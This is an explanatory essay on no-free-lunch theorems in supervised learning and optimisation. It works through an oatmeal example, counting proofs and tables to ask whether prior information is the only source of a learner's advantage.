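# Do no-free-lunch theorems make prior information the only source of learning advantage?

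## The claim and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. There are versions for prediction and for search, which means finding a good solution among many candidates. The earliest results date from the 1990s, and people still disagree about what follows from them.

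Researchers often conclude that when one method beats another, the advantage must come from prior information about which problems occur. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a similar claim in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, that any method that makes meaningful predictions starts from a bias that did not come from the data. The conclusion about prior information does not follow from the theorems alone but requires further premises. It is also usually stated using the word "source", which has more than one meaning.

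The question also arises when evaluators use tests to judge an AI model's goals, because two hypotheses about those goals can predict the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. If only prior information can favour one hypothesis over the other, the evaluator has to say what that information is and where it came from.

### A learning problem at breakfast

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces the subject with bowls of oatmeal. In a version of its example, a hotel guest wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty before she tries it. She can observe whether it is hot or cold, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it smells. The inputs are the eight possible combinations of these features.

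The target is the true rule that assigns an output, "tasty" or "not tasty", to each input. With two possible outputs for each of eight inputs, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible targets, and the guest does not know which is the true one. After a week she has tried six of the eight bowls. All four cold ones were not tasty, and the two hot dull ones were tasty. These six bowls and their outputs are her training data. The two hot bright bowls, one with a smell and one without, are the unseen cases.

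A learner here is any mapping from training data to predictions. This includes a rule that extends the pattern in the data, a rule that predicts the reverse of the pattern, and a rule that always predicts "tasty" regardless of the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress this generality because the theorems compare all such mappings, without favoring those that people would call sensible.

The off-training-set error is the error rate on only those inputs that were not in the training data. For the guest it can be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on how many of the two remaining bowls she gets wrong. Most of learning theory instead uses the i.i.d. risk, the expected error on a fresh input drawn independently from the same distribution as the training inputs. A fresh draw may repeat a bowl she has already tried, in which case she can get it right from memory.

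Suppose two learners respond to the six bowls with different rules. One outputs "tasty exactly when hot" and the other "tasty exactly when hot and dull". Both rules fit the six bowls perfectly, but they give different predictions for both remaining bowls. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some predictions over others that fit the data equally well. People have such biases too. Ebtekar and colleagues ask for the value at 0 of an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, given that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone will want to answer 0, on the rule $f(x) = x$. But the rule $f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, in arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18, fits the same three observations and gives 9, so the preference for 0 must come from something other than the data.

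One way to make a bias explicit is a prior over targets, a probability distribution fixed before any data are seen. A uniform prior gives each of the 256 oatmeal targets a probability of 1/256. After six bowls, four targets remain, still equally probable, so each unseen bowl is as likely to be tasty as not. Suppose instead that the prior puts one half on "tasty exactly when hot" and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 255 targets. Then the same six bowls raise the probability of the favoured rule to 255/258, or about 99 per cent. The guest has tasted the same food in both cases, so her predictions differ only because of the prior.

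Prior information is justified knowledge, held before seeing the data, about which targets are likely. The guest has prior information if the cook has told her that the kitchen gets the oats right only when it serves them hot. A programmer who adds an arbitrary rule for breaking ties gives the learner an inductive bias without having any prior information.

A learner has an advantage when its expected error on the targets that occur is lower than that of another learner or of random guessing. There is a match when the learner's inductive bias suits those targets, whether or not anyone knows that it does.

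### From Hume to the theorems

The worry behind this claim is much older than machine learning. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* begins its account with David Hume, who wrote in 1739–1740 that even when two things have always occurred together in our experience, we have no reason to infer anything about things beyond that experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald present his argument as a dilemma. Inductive reasoning seems to rest on a principle that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot establish this principle, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the resemblance ends tomorrow. Experience cannot establish it either, because citing induction's past success already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. If those are the only two routes, induction has no justification. Philosophers have offered several replies. The no-free-lunch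 theorems resemble the part of Hume's argument about logic, because they concern what one can prove about a learner before looking at the world.

(Hume's "uniform" and the theorems' "uniform" point in opposite directions. A uniform nature is a regular one. A uniform distribution over targets gives most of its weight to targets with no pattern whatever.)

David Wolpert published early versions of the results in 1992. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between fitting the training data and doing well outside them. He concluded that anyone who relies on such a link in the real world is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, described a balance between good performance in some learning situations and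 equally bad performance in others. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a study of his law, quotes him as calling generalisation "a zero-sum enterprise".

The best-known statement for prediction came two years later, in Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). It showed that for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which the first has the lower off-training-set error as there are targets on which the second does. Wolpert's standard illustration is cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back part of the data and keeps whichever method predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts it worst, yet by Wolpert's result it wins as often as cross-validation. His companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*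 (1996), examined the senses in which learners do differ a priori.

Wolpert and Macready (1997) then proved corresponding theorems for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The paper became the most famous of the group, with over 10,000 citations on Google Scholar by the summer of 2020.

### The argument

Written out, the route from the theorems to the claim about prior information has four premises:

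1. Averaged uniformly over targets, all learners have equal off-training-set error.
2. The uniform average is the right baseline for someone who has no information.
3. A learner departs from that baseline only by matching a non-uniform distribution of targets.
4. Only information held before the data allows anyone to bring about such a match on purpose.

So prior information is the only source of advantage.

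Premise 1 is the mathematical part. In the oatmeal case, the guest's error averages one half over the four targets still possible, whatever she predicts for the last two bowls.

Premise 2 applies this fact about an average to what a person should expect. On this reasoning, a guest with no information has no grounds for giving one target more weight than another, so the uniform average describes her position and she should expect to be wrong half the time. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions and for comparing methods without any assumption about the distribution. He does not ask anyone to believe in it, so someone who wants the four-premise argument has to defend premise 2 separately.

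Premise 3 is easiest to see with a small calculation. Imagine many hotels, each with its own target, in all of which the first six bowls came out as they did for the guest. Let $p_2$ be the share of hotels in which both of the remaining bowls are tasty, $p_1$ the share in which exactly one is, and $p_0$ the share in which neither is. A learner that predicts "tasty" for both has an expected error of

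$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_1 + p_0 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_0 - p_2).$$

The learner beats random guessing if and only if $p_2$ is larger than $p_0$, meaning that the distribution of hotels favors the learner's guess. If exactly one of the two bowls is tasty in every hotel, the learner is still wrong half the time, even though the distribution is far from uniform. Wolpert makes the general point that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it meets, and that knowing only that the distribution is non-uniform is not enough to choose a method.

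Premise 1 also covers a learner that uses the data to decide which rule to favour. The guest might set aside two of her six bowls, see which of her rules predicts them better, and use that one. This procedure takes in training data and puts out predictions, so it is itself a learner, and its average error on the unseen bowls is again one half. The same is true of any cleverer way of using the six bowls. Whatever makes her favour the right rule must therefore be in place before the data arrive, and if it was put there deliberately, somebody must have known which rule to favour. Wolpert and Macready write that in search, too, structure in the problems "must be known and reflected directly in the choice of algorithm" before it can justify that choice.

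"Before the data" here means before the data of the current problem. The guest may have often eaten oatmeal in other hotels. In this argument, what she learned there counts as prior information for this hotel, provided it was justified.

### Three readings of "source"

The conclusion that prior information is the only source of advantage can mean at least three things, and people who repeat it do not always mean the same one.

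On the match reading, the source of an advantage is the fit between the learner's bias and the targets that occur, however that fit arose. Wolpert and Macready allow for a fit that arises by chance when they write that, if an algorithm has no knowledge of the problem built into it, good results depend on a "fortuitous matching" between algorithm and problem.

On the assumption reading, a learner's advantage comes from a commitment in its design about what targets are like. Wolpert's 1992 remark about an implicit assumption fits this reading, as does the inductive bias external to the data that Ebtekar and colleagues describe. An assumption need not be knowledge. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that most practitioners of Bayesian machine learning do not treat the prior as a literal record of their beliefs, and may choose it partly for computational convenience. Such a prior still affects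 the predictions.

On the knowledge reading, the advantage comes from someone's justified prior knowledge about which targets are likely. Strictly speaking, prior information is knowledge of this kind, so the conclusion, read literally, is a claim about knowledge.

A lucky guesser shows how far the match reading differs from the knowledge reading. Suppose that the guest has no idea what makes oatmeal good. She writes each of the four possible sets of predictions for the two unseen bowls on a slip of paper, draws one, and sticks to it. She draws "both tasty", and both bowls are tasty. Her error on those bowls is zero, while a guest who tosses a coin for each bowl is wrong half the time. She has an advantage by the definition above, and her rule matches the target, but she has no prior information. Another guest follows the same rule because he talked to the cook. Their predictions and errors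 are identical, so nobody could tell from their scores which of them knew something.

Drawing a slip at random is no better than tossing coins. Before she draws, her expected error is one half on every target, so if the learner is the whole procedure, including the draw, it has no advantage. But the rule on the slip is also a learner, since it is a fixed mapping from data to predictions, and the definition of advantage applies to it regardless of how she got it.

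Something similar can happen to a whole research field. Decision trees are learners that classify a case by asking a series of questions. Researchers often prune them, cutting away branches that fit the training data too closely. *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* argues that where pruning has done well in empirical tests, it did so because of the choice of test problems, not because of the methods themselves. If that is right, pruning matched the test problems, and the good scores gave researchers no reason to think they had found a generally better way to learn.

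Ebtekar and colleagues prove a limit on how far any predictor can outdo a certain idealised one. The limit is the amount of information that the predictor's own program shares with the data, which they describe as the extent to which it "knew the answer" in advance (their quotation marks). Shared information in this sense is a match between two strings of symbols and doesn't require knowledge. A program filled with random digits would have it too if the digits happened to agree with the data.

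So the conclusion is nearly true by definition on the match reading, but false on the knowledge reading if it covers every advantage a learner might have, including by luck. The words "on purpose" in premise 4 exclude the lucky guesser, but the conclusion that "prior information is the only source of advantage" omits those words. With them restored, the claim is that nobody can deliberately secure an advantage, or be entitled to expect one, without justified knowledge held before seeing the data.

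## No-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning

The argument's first premise is that all learners have the same off-training-set error when every target counts equally. This is a theorem about supervised learning, in which each training example pairs an input with its output, and it holds only under certain conditions. Several related results are also called no-free-lunch theorems, a name that Wolpert credits to the computer scientist David Haussler, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note. Some of these results do not average over targets, and they support different conclusions.

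### Wolpert's theorem and its conditions

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, starts from finite sets of inputs and outputs. Given a training set $d$ of $m$ examples, a learner returns a hypothesis $h$, a guess at the whole target $f$.

The learner's cost $C$ is its average loss on inputs outside the training set, weighted, for example, by how often each input occurs in practice. Wolpert regards this off-training-set measure as a tool for separating what a learner generalises from what it remembers, rather than as right or wrong. The choice of measure matters very little with a realistic number of inputs, though it matters a great deal with eight bowls of oatmeal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for inputs made up of $k$ yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. After $n$ training examples, the expected off-training-set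 error and the expected i.i.d. risk differ by at most $n2^{-k}$. With forty features and a million examples, that is less than one in a million.

The loss also has to be homogeneous, meaning that for each possible loss value, the number of true outputs that would produce it is the same whatever the learner predicts. The zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, meets this condition. With $K$ possible outputs, any prediction has a loss of 0 for one true output and 1 for the other $K-1$. Squared error does not meet the condition. If the guest rates her oatmeal 0, 1 or 2 and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and her rating, predicting 1 gives a loss of at most 1, while predicting 0 can give a loss of 4. With such losses, some learners do better than others even on the uniform average.

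The last condition is that the training set depends on the target only through its outputs at the sampled inputs. Wolpert calls such data "vertical". The condition allows noise in the sampled outputs but rules out leaks of information about the unseen ones. Suppose a cook knows how all eight bowls taste and chooses six for the guest to try, holding back as many tasty ones as he can. A guest who predicts "tasty" for both missing bowls is right about both on 247 of the 256 targets. She is right about one of them on the eight targets with a single tasty bowl, and wrong about both only when nothing is tasty. Her average error is 5/256, or about 2 per cent, even though every target counts equally. Her advantage comes from how the cook selects the bowls, not from any fact about which targets are likely.

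Under these conditions, Wolpert has two main results. The first is that for every possible cost $c$, the sum over all targets

$$\sum_f P(C = c \mid f, m)$$

is the same for every learner. The second is that if the prior over targets is uniform, then $P(C = c \mid d)$ is the same for every learner, given any particular training set $d$. The first result averages over all the training sets that each target might produce, while the second applies to someone who has one training set in hand. Both cover the probability of each cost as well as the average cost, so on the uniform average no learner is safer than another either. A learner that is badly wrong less often than its rivals on some targets is badly wrong more often on others.

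Schaffer's conservation law is the same fact with performance measured differently. With two possible outputs, he counts accuracy above one half as positive performance and accuracy below one half as negative. Any learner's total performance over all targets is then zero.

### The proof by counting

When the data contain no noise, the theorem can be proved by counting alone. Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs and $K$ possible outputs, and the training set covers $m$ distinct inputs, leaving $u = N - m$ unseen. The data fix the target at the $m$ sampled inputs and do not constrain it at the other $u$, so $K^u$ targets agree with the data.

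Take any learner and look at its predictions for the $u$ unseen inputs. To find a target on which exactly $j$ of these predictions are wrong, one chooses the $j$ inputs where the target differs from the predictions, and then one of the $K-1$ other outputs at each of them. The number of such targets is therefore

$$\binom{u}{j}(K-1)^j.$$

This formula does not depend on the learner's predictions. For each $j$, the number of targets on which a learner is wrong about exactly $j$ inputs is the same for all learners. Every learner's average error is $(K-1)/K$, which is one half when there are two outputs.

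For the guest who has tried six of eight bowls, $u = 2$ and $K = 2$. The formula gives one target with no errors, two targets with one error, and one target with two errors. The table shows her off-training-set error for each pair of predictions she might make about the last two bowls, with T for "tasty" and N for "not tasty".

| Her prediction | Truth NN | Truth NT | Truth TN | Truth TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
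| NN | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| NT | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| TN | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| TT | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each row contains the same four numbers in a different order. Sterkenburg and Grünwald extend this to every possible set of results. The six tasted bowls have $2^6 = 64$ possible sets of results, and each is consistent with four targets. So over all 256 targets, every learner has an error of 0 on 64 of them, 1/2 on 128, and 1 on the remaining 64. This is true even of a learner that changes its predictions completely from one set of results to another.

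Noise in the training data does not change the argument much. For a given training set, we can group the targets by their outputs at the sampled inputs. Because the data are vertical, all targets in a group have the same probability of producing that training set. Each group also contains every way of filling in the unseen inputs, so the same count applies within it. If the loss takes more than two values, homogeneity ensures that the count is still the same for every prediction.

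The target may also be random, so that the same kind of bowl is tasty on some mornings and not on others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald then take "uniform" to mean that, for each input, the probability of "tasty" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every learner's expected off-training-set error is again one half, whatever the distribution of the inputs, since only the outputs have to be uniform.

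The loose statement that two learners each beat the other on equally many targets is literally true for a single training set with two possible outputs. Flipping a target's outputs at the unseen inputs where the learners disagree swaps their errors, so every win for one learner pairs up with an equal win for the other. The statement can fail once one averages over training sets. Suppose there are two bowls and the guest tastes one at random. After a bad bowl, learner A predicts that the other is bad and learner B predicts that it is tasty. After a tasty bowl, both predict "tasty". If both bowls are bad, A's error is 0 and B's is 1. If exactly one is bad, A's expected error is 1 and B's is 1/2. If both are tasty, neither makes an error. B wins on two targets and A on only one, but A's win is twice as large, so both average 1/2 over the four targets. Wolpert therefore adds that one has to weight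 the wins by their size.

### What the prior contributes

The theorem is a special case of a formula that covers every prior. In Wolpert's work it gives the probability of each possible cost, and the version for the average cost is

$$E(C \mid d) = \sum_{h}\sum_{f} P(h \mid d)\, M(h, f)\, P(f \mid d).$$

$M(h,f)$ is the error of hypothesis $h$ on target $f$, as in the table above. The term $P(h \mid d)$ describes only the learner, while $P(f \mid d)$ is the probability of each target given the data, whatever the learner. For a learner that always makes the same predictions from the same data, the formula reduces to an inner product, which is the sum of the entries in the learner's row of the table, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding target. Before there are any data, these probabilities are the prior.

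Suppose that a guest faces two bowls and has tasted neither. Her prior gives NN a probability of 0.6, NT 0.1, TN 0.1 and TT 0.2. A learner that predicts NN has the expected error

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.1 \times \tfrac12 + 0.1 \times \tfrac12 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.3.$$

Predicting TT gives an expected error of 0.7, and the two mixed predictions each give 0.5. Under the uniform prior, all four predictions have the same expected error because every row of the table has the same sum.

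Now let the prior be 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. It is far from uniform, yet every learner has an expected error of exactly 0.5. This is because each bowl on its own is still as likely to be tasty as not, and when both bowls are unseen, the expected error depends only on those two chances.

Such a prior becomes useful once the guest has tasted one bowl. The two bowls are alike with probability 0.8, so a learner that predicts the second will match the first has an expected error of 0.2. But the prior 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 is just as far from uniform, and under it the same learner has an expected error of 0.8. Someone who knows only that the prior is not uniform cannot tell whether to repeat the first result or reverse it. Non-uniformity alone is therefore not enough to choose a learner, as Wolpert insists.

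He supports the point with a further theorem, which averages over priors instead of targets. A prior over $n$ targets is a list of $n$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1. One can therefore take all such lists, give them equal weight, and ask how a learner performs on average across them. Wolpert writes out the proof for search, and it carries over to learning step by step. Let $e_A(f)$ be learner A's expected off-training-set error on target $f$. On a prior $\pi$, its expected error is the sum of $\pi(f)\,e_A(f)$ over all targets. To average this over all priors, one only has to average $\pi(f)$, because $e_A(f)$ does not depend on the prior. By symmetry the average of $\pi(f)$ is the same for every target, so it must be $1/n$. The result is

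$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_f e_A(f),$$

which is the uniform average over targets, and the first theorem already makes that equal for all learners. So if A does better than B on some set of priors, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. The prior 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, for instance, has a mirror image, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, on which the learner that predicts TT has the error of 0.3.

Wolpert calls the result for averages over priors the main message of the theorems, because it does not single out a uniform prior over targets. The proof suggests that the result adds less than it seems to, since weighting all priors equally implies giving all targets equal probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object along these lines that the doubt about uniform averages moves from targets to priors.

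### A worst case without an average

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a different kind of no-free-lunch theorem in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), for two possible outputs and i.i.d. risk. For any learner given $m$ training examples, where $m$ is at most half the number of possible inputs, there is a task, consisting of a target and a distribution of inputs, on which the learner's risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Another learner has zero risk on the same task.

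The proof considers a uniform distribution over any $2m$ inputs and every possible target on them. A sample of $m$ examples leaves at least half of these inputs unseen. By the counting argument, the learner's error on the unseen inputs averages one half over the targets. So even if it makes no errors on the inputs it has seen, its risk averages at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. At least one target must therefore give the learner an expected risk of at least $\tfrac14$.

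Fix such a target, and let $p$ be the probability that the sample leaves the learner with a risk of 1/8 or more. The risk can never exceed 1, so

$$\tfrac14 \;\le\; p \times 1 + (1-p) \times \tfrac18,$$

and solving for $p$ gives $p \ge 1/7$. The learner that succeeds on this task may be one that ignores its data and always outputs the right target.

In the oatmeal example, the guest might try a randomly chosen bowl on each of four mornings. The probability that any given bowl remains untasted is then $(7/8)^4$, or about 0.59. If she remembers every bowl she tasted, her risk averages about 0.29 over the 256 targets, so it is at least that high on some target.

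The proof averages a learner's error uniformly over targets, but the theorem does not assume that all targets are equally likely. On at least one target, the error must be as high as the average, whether or not the average describes anything real. Every learner therefore has a task on which it fails, even if it is absurd to treat all targets alike.

The worst case gets worse as the number of inputs grows. With $100m$ inputs instead of $2m$, the sample leaves at least 99 per cent of them unseen, and the average risk is at least 0.495. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, state the general result. For every learner and every sample size, there is a task with a perfect rule on which the learner's expected risk is as close to one half as one likes, or even higher.

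The nearest-neighbour method labels a new case by a vote among the most similar training examples. If the number of voters grows at a suitable rate, the method's risk approaches the lowest possible risk on any task as the training data increase without limit. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that this well-known result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, despite seeming to contradict it, because the order of choices differs. The no-free-lunch theorem fixes the sample size first, and the bad task depends on it, whereas the nearest-neighbour result fixes the task first and then lets the sample grow for as long as necessary. Nobody can say in advance how much data a task will need, so the nearest-neighbour result gives no guarantee for any particular sample size.

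Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that one can choose a successful rival that uses its data. This addresses the concern that it might seem too easy to call a task "learnable" when the successful learner just outputs the answer. The rival has a list of possible rules and picks whichever makes the fewest errors on the training set. If the list is short and contains the target, this learner will do well with a moderate number of examples. It would do badly on other tasks, where its list contains nothing useful.

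### Predicting an endless sequence

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls theorems like Wolpert's "measure-relative" because they depend on how one weights the possible situations. He calls theorems like the textbook's "absolute". His own absolute results are about a learner that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and predicts each bit before it appears.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of three mornings of oatmeal, where a learner makes a prediction before each breakfast based only on the earlier ones. There are eight possible sequences, few enough to count the mistakes on each. Every learner makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one.

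Infinite sequences are too numerous to count in this way, so Belot instead asks which of them a learner masters, meaning that it predicts every bit correctly from some point on. A mastered sequence is a finite opening followed by the bits the learner predicts from there. There are only as many finite openings as whole numbers, so the mastered sequences fit in a numbered list. No numbered list can contain every infinite sequence, so in this sense every learner fails on far more sequences than it masters.

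A weaker standard counts a learner as successful on a sequence if its proportion of mistakes shrinks to zero, even if it never stops making them. By this standard, the learner succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so Belot compares the two sets by means of a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence by a finite block of bits, and the second player wins if the learner fails on the resulting infinite sequence. She can always win by doubling the sequence's length on each turn, making each new bit the opposite of what the learner predicts. At the end of each of her turns, the learner has been wrong at least half the time, so its proportion of mistakes cannot shrink to zero. Mathematicians call a set that the second player can always avoid in this game "meagre" and treat its members as extremely rare, and the sequences on which the learner succeeds form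 such a set.

These results are about how hard the problem is for every learner. Belot also compares learners with one another. Every learner has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite, and no sequence is a success for both.

Belot also shows that every learner can be improved on, so no learner is best. A learner that always predicts 1, for example, masters exactly those sequences that contain only 1s from some point on. A second learner also starts by predicting 1, but after its first mistake it predicts that each bit will differ from the one before, and it switches between these two rules whenever it is wrong. If a sequence ends in all 1s or in strict alternation, this learner eventually settles on the right rule, so it masters every sequence that the first learner masters as well as the alternating ones. He proves that a similar construction works for any learner,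 including the second one.

Both comparisons still hold if we consider only learners that a computer could run. Belot quotes an early version of this result by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". Belot also proves similar results for learners that give the probability of the next bit instead of a definite prediction.

The improved learner is better than the original by Belot's standard, but this is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. On the uniform average, both learners are wrong exactly half the time over the first three bits, or the first thousand. The improved learner masters additional sequences, but the probability of producing a sequence that either learner masters by tossing a fair coin forever is zero, so its extra successes don't affect the average.

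### Two claims that share a name

Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend replacing the claim that all learners are equal with the claim that there is no universal learner, meaning that every learner does badly in some situation where another does well. This claim requires no weighting of situations, and it allows some learners to be better than others. The textbook theorem and Belot's comparisons are both claims of this kind.

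The table for the two unseen bowls shows that learners can differ in average error even when no learner is universal. Suppose the guest knows that the two bowls cannot both be tasty, so that only NN, NT and TN remain possible. Every prediction still has an error of at least one half on one of these targets, where another prediction is perfect, so there is still no universal learner. But the learners are no longer equal on average. With the three targets weighted equally, the average error is 1/3 for predicting NN, 1/2 for each of the mixed predictions, and 2/3 for predicting TT.

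The claim that all learners are equal can also hold where the claim that there is no universal learner fails. The second claim means that each learner fails at some task that another could manage. Belot quotes Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, that "no learner can succeed on all learnable tasks". Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider a world with only one possible situation, in which a fair coin decides every unseen output. All learners then have the same expected error of one half, so none does badly where another does well.

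The first premise of the argument is a claim of equality. Equality adds to the other theorems the result that each learner's failures exactly balance its successes, and this result depends on weights that treat the unseen outputs symmetrically. Someone who rejects the uniform average can still use the other theorems to show that every learner has an inductive bias and will fail somewhere because of it, but can no longer infer that a learner without prior information should expect to do no better than chance.

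## No-free-lunch theorems for optimisation

In optimisation, the task is to find a good candidate rather than to predict an output. Suppose the hotel's cook wants a good cooking time for his oatmeal and can try 5, 10 or 15 minutes. Each cooking time has a value, 1 if the bowl turns out well and 0 if not, and he can learn that value only by cooking the bowl. The target is again the true rule from inputs to outputs, which here maps cooking times to values. Researchers call this black-box search because the cook knows nothing about the target except the values he has found.

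A search method is a rule for choosing the next candidate from the candidates tried so far and their values. Wolpert and Macready assume that the sets of candidates and values are finite, as they are on a digital computer, which typically stores a number in 32 or 64 bits. They also assume that a method never tries the same candidate twice, and that its score depends only on the sequence of values it has found. The score could be the best value so far, or the number of bowls the cook needs to get a good one.

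### Why all search methods tie

Under these conditions, for any number of trials $m$ and any sequence $v$ of $m$ values, the sum over all targets

$$\sum_f P(v \mid f, m, a)$$

is the same for every method $a$. Any score computed from $v$ therefore has the same uniform average for every method. One might expect a method that moves towards better candidates to beat one that moves towards worse ones, but on this average they tie.

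Three cooking times and two values give $2^3 = 8$ targets, few enough to check by hand. One cook always tries 5, 10 and 15 minutes in that order. Another starts with 10, then tries 5 if that bowl is good or 15 if it is bad, and tries the remaining time last. In the table, the target 011 is bad at 5 minutes and good at 10 and 15. The other columns give the values each cook finds, in the order he finds them.

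| Target | First cook | Second cook |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 011 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 101 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 111 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Each cook's column contains each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. The cook's method fixes the first cooking time, the first value then fixes the second time, and so on, so anyone who knows the method can work out the target from the sequence. Different targets therefore give different sequences, and since there are eight targets, all eight sequences appear. If the cook stops after two bowls, each of the four possible pairs of values occurs twice. The same reasoning works for any finite number of candidates and values.

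As with learners, two cooks with equal averages can beat each other by different margins. Across the seven targets with at least one good time, each cook needs a total of 11 bowls to find a good time for every target, but only the first cook ever wins by two bowls. Wolpert and Macready call such differences "head-to-head" distinctions.

Search can still succeed when all methods tie. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) give the average number of trials any method needs to find a good candidate as $(N+1)/(n+1)$, when $n$ of $N$ candidates are good and could be anywhere. With a million candidates, a thousand of them good, every method averages about 999 trials, the same as blind guessing.

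### Sets of targets that preserve the tie

Wolpert and Macready proved that search methods tie over the set of all targets. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 exactly which smaller sets also produce a tie. A set of targets is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any target in the set among the inputs always gives a target in the set. When all targets in a set count equally, search methods tie on every score if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

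The three targets with exactly one good cooking time form a set that is closed under permutation. If a cook knows only that exactly one time is good, every order takes two bowls on average, so he has no reason to try one time before another. If he also knows that 15 minutes is too long, only 100 and 010 remain, and the set is no longer closed. Trying 5 minutes and then 10 now takes 1.5 bowls on average, while starting with 15 takes 2.5.

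Igel and Toussaint extend the result to targets that are not equally likely. All methods tie on every score if and only if targets that contain the same values the same number of times are equally likely. For the cook, this means that a target's probability may depend on how many good times it has, but not on where they are. A prior that puts 99 per cent on "exactly one good time", split evenly among the three places, is far from uniform but gives no search method an advantage, because a prior helps only if it favours some places over others.

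To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that 100 is more likely than 010. One cook tries 5, 10, 15 and another tries 10, 5, 15. The first finds the sequence 1, 0, 0 only on the target 100, and the second finds it only on 010. If the score is 1 for finding this sequence and 0 otherwise, each cook's average score is the probability of the corresponding target, so the first cook has the higher average.

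That score is artificial, and methods may still tie on the scores people care about. Igel and Toussaint say that a failure of the condition ensures only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". Suppose the only targets are 100 and 011, equally likely. A cook who can make only one bowl has an even chance of success whichever time he picks. With two bowls, his method matters. If he starts with 10 and it is bad, he should try 5 next, because 15 must also be bad.

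### How rare closed sets are

To build a closed set, one has to take either all or none of the targets with a given number of good times. With three candidates and two values, a target can have zero, one, two or three good times, which makes four groups and $2^4 - 1 = 15$ non-empty closed sets. Eight targets have $2^8 - 1 = 255$ non-empty sets altogether, so about 6 per cent are closed. For $N$ candidates and $K$ values, Igel and Toussaint give the share as

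$$\frac{2^{\binom{N+K-1}{N}} - 1}{2^{K^N} - 1}.$$

With two possible values and four candidates, 31 of the 65,535 nonempty sets of functions are closed under permutation of the candidates, or about 0.05 per cent. With five candidates, 63 of about 4.3 billion are closed. If the functions can have unequal probabilities, the chance that a randomly chosen prior meets the no-free-lunch condition is zero.

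These figures alone are weak evidence about real problems, because they weight every set of targets equally. This repeats the doubtful step of the uniform average, which weights every target equally. Igel and Toussaint consider whether the rare closed sets are the ones people meet in practice. They argue that in most real problems some candidates are neighbours and others are not. Five minutes is next to 10 but not next to 15. If, for instance, the best value never occurs right next to the worst in a class of targets, that class is not closed, because shuffling the candidates could put the two side by side.

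Suppose the good cooking times always form an unbroken stretch. This excludes only 101, leaving seven targets. The set of seven is not closed under permutation, because it contains 110 but not 101, which has the same values in a different order. Ten minutes is good on four of the seven targets, while 5 and 15 minutes are each good on three, so the cook should try 10 minutes first.

In *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, Streeter (2003) restates the condition in terms of learning. Methods perform equally well if and only if, whatever the trials so far have shown, all untried candidates have the same probability of having any given value. He imagines sampling 1,000 candidates from each of two families and finding average values of 0.7 and 0.3. Someone who accepts the condition has to treat the difference as an extreme coincidence and expect the next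 candidate from the first family to be no better than one from the second. Most people would bet on the first family, and so reject the condition. Their willingness to bet is an inductive bias, but Streeter's example doesn't supply the justification that would make it prior information.

### A search for violations

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, used a computer to look for differences in performance between the 24 fixed orders in which one can try four candidates. The task was to find a candidate labelled 0, for each of the 16 ways of labelling the candidates 0 or 1. As the theorem requires, every order needed exactly 30 trials in total, counting four for the labelling with no 0.

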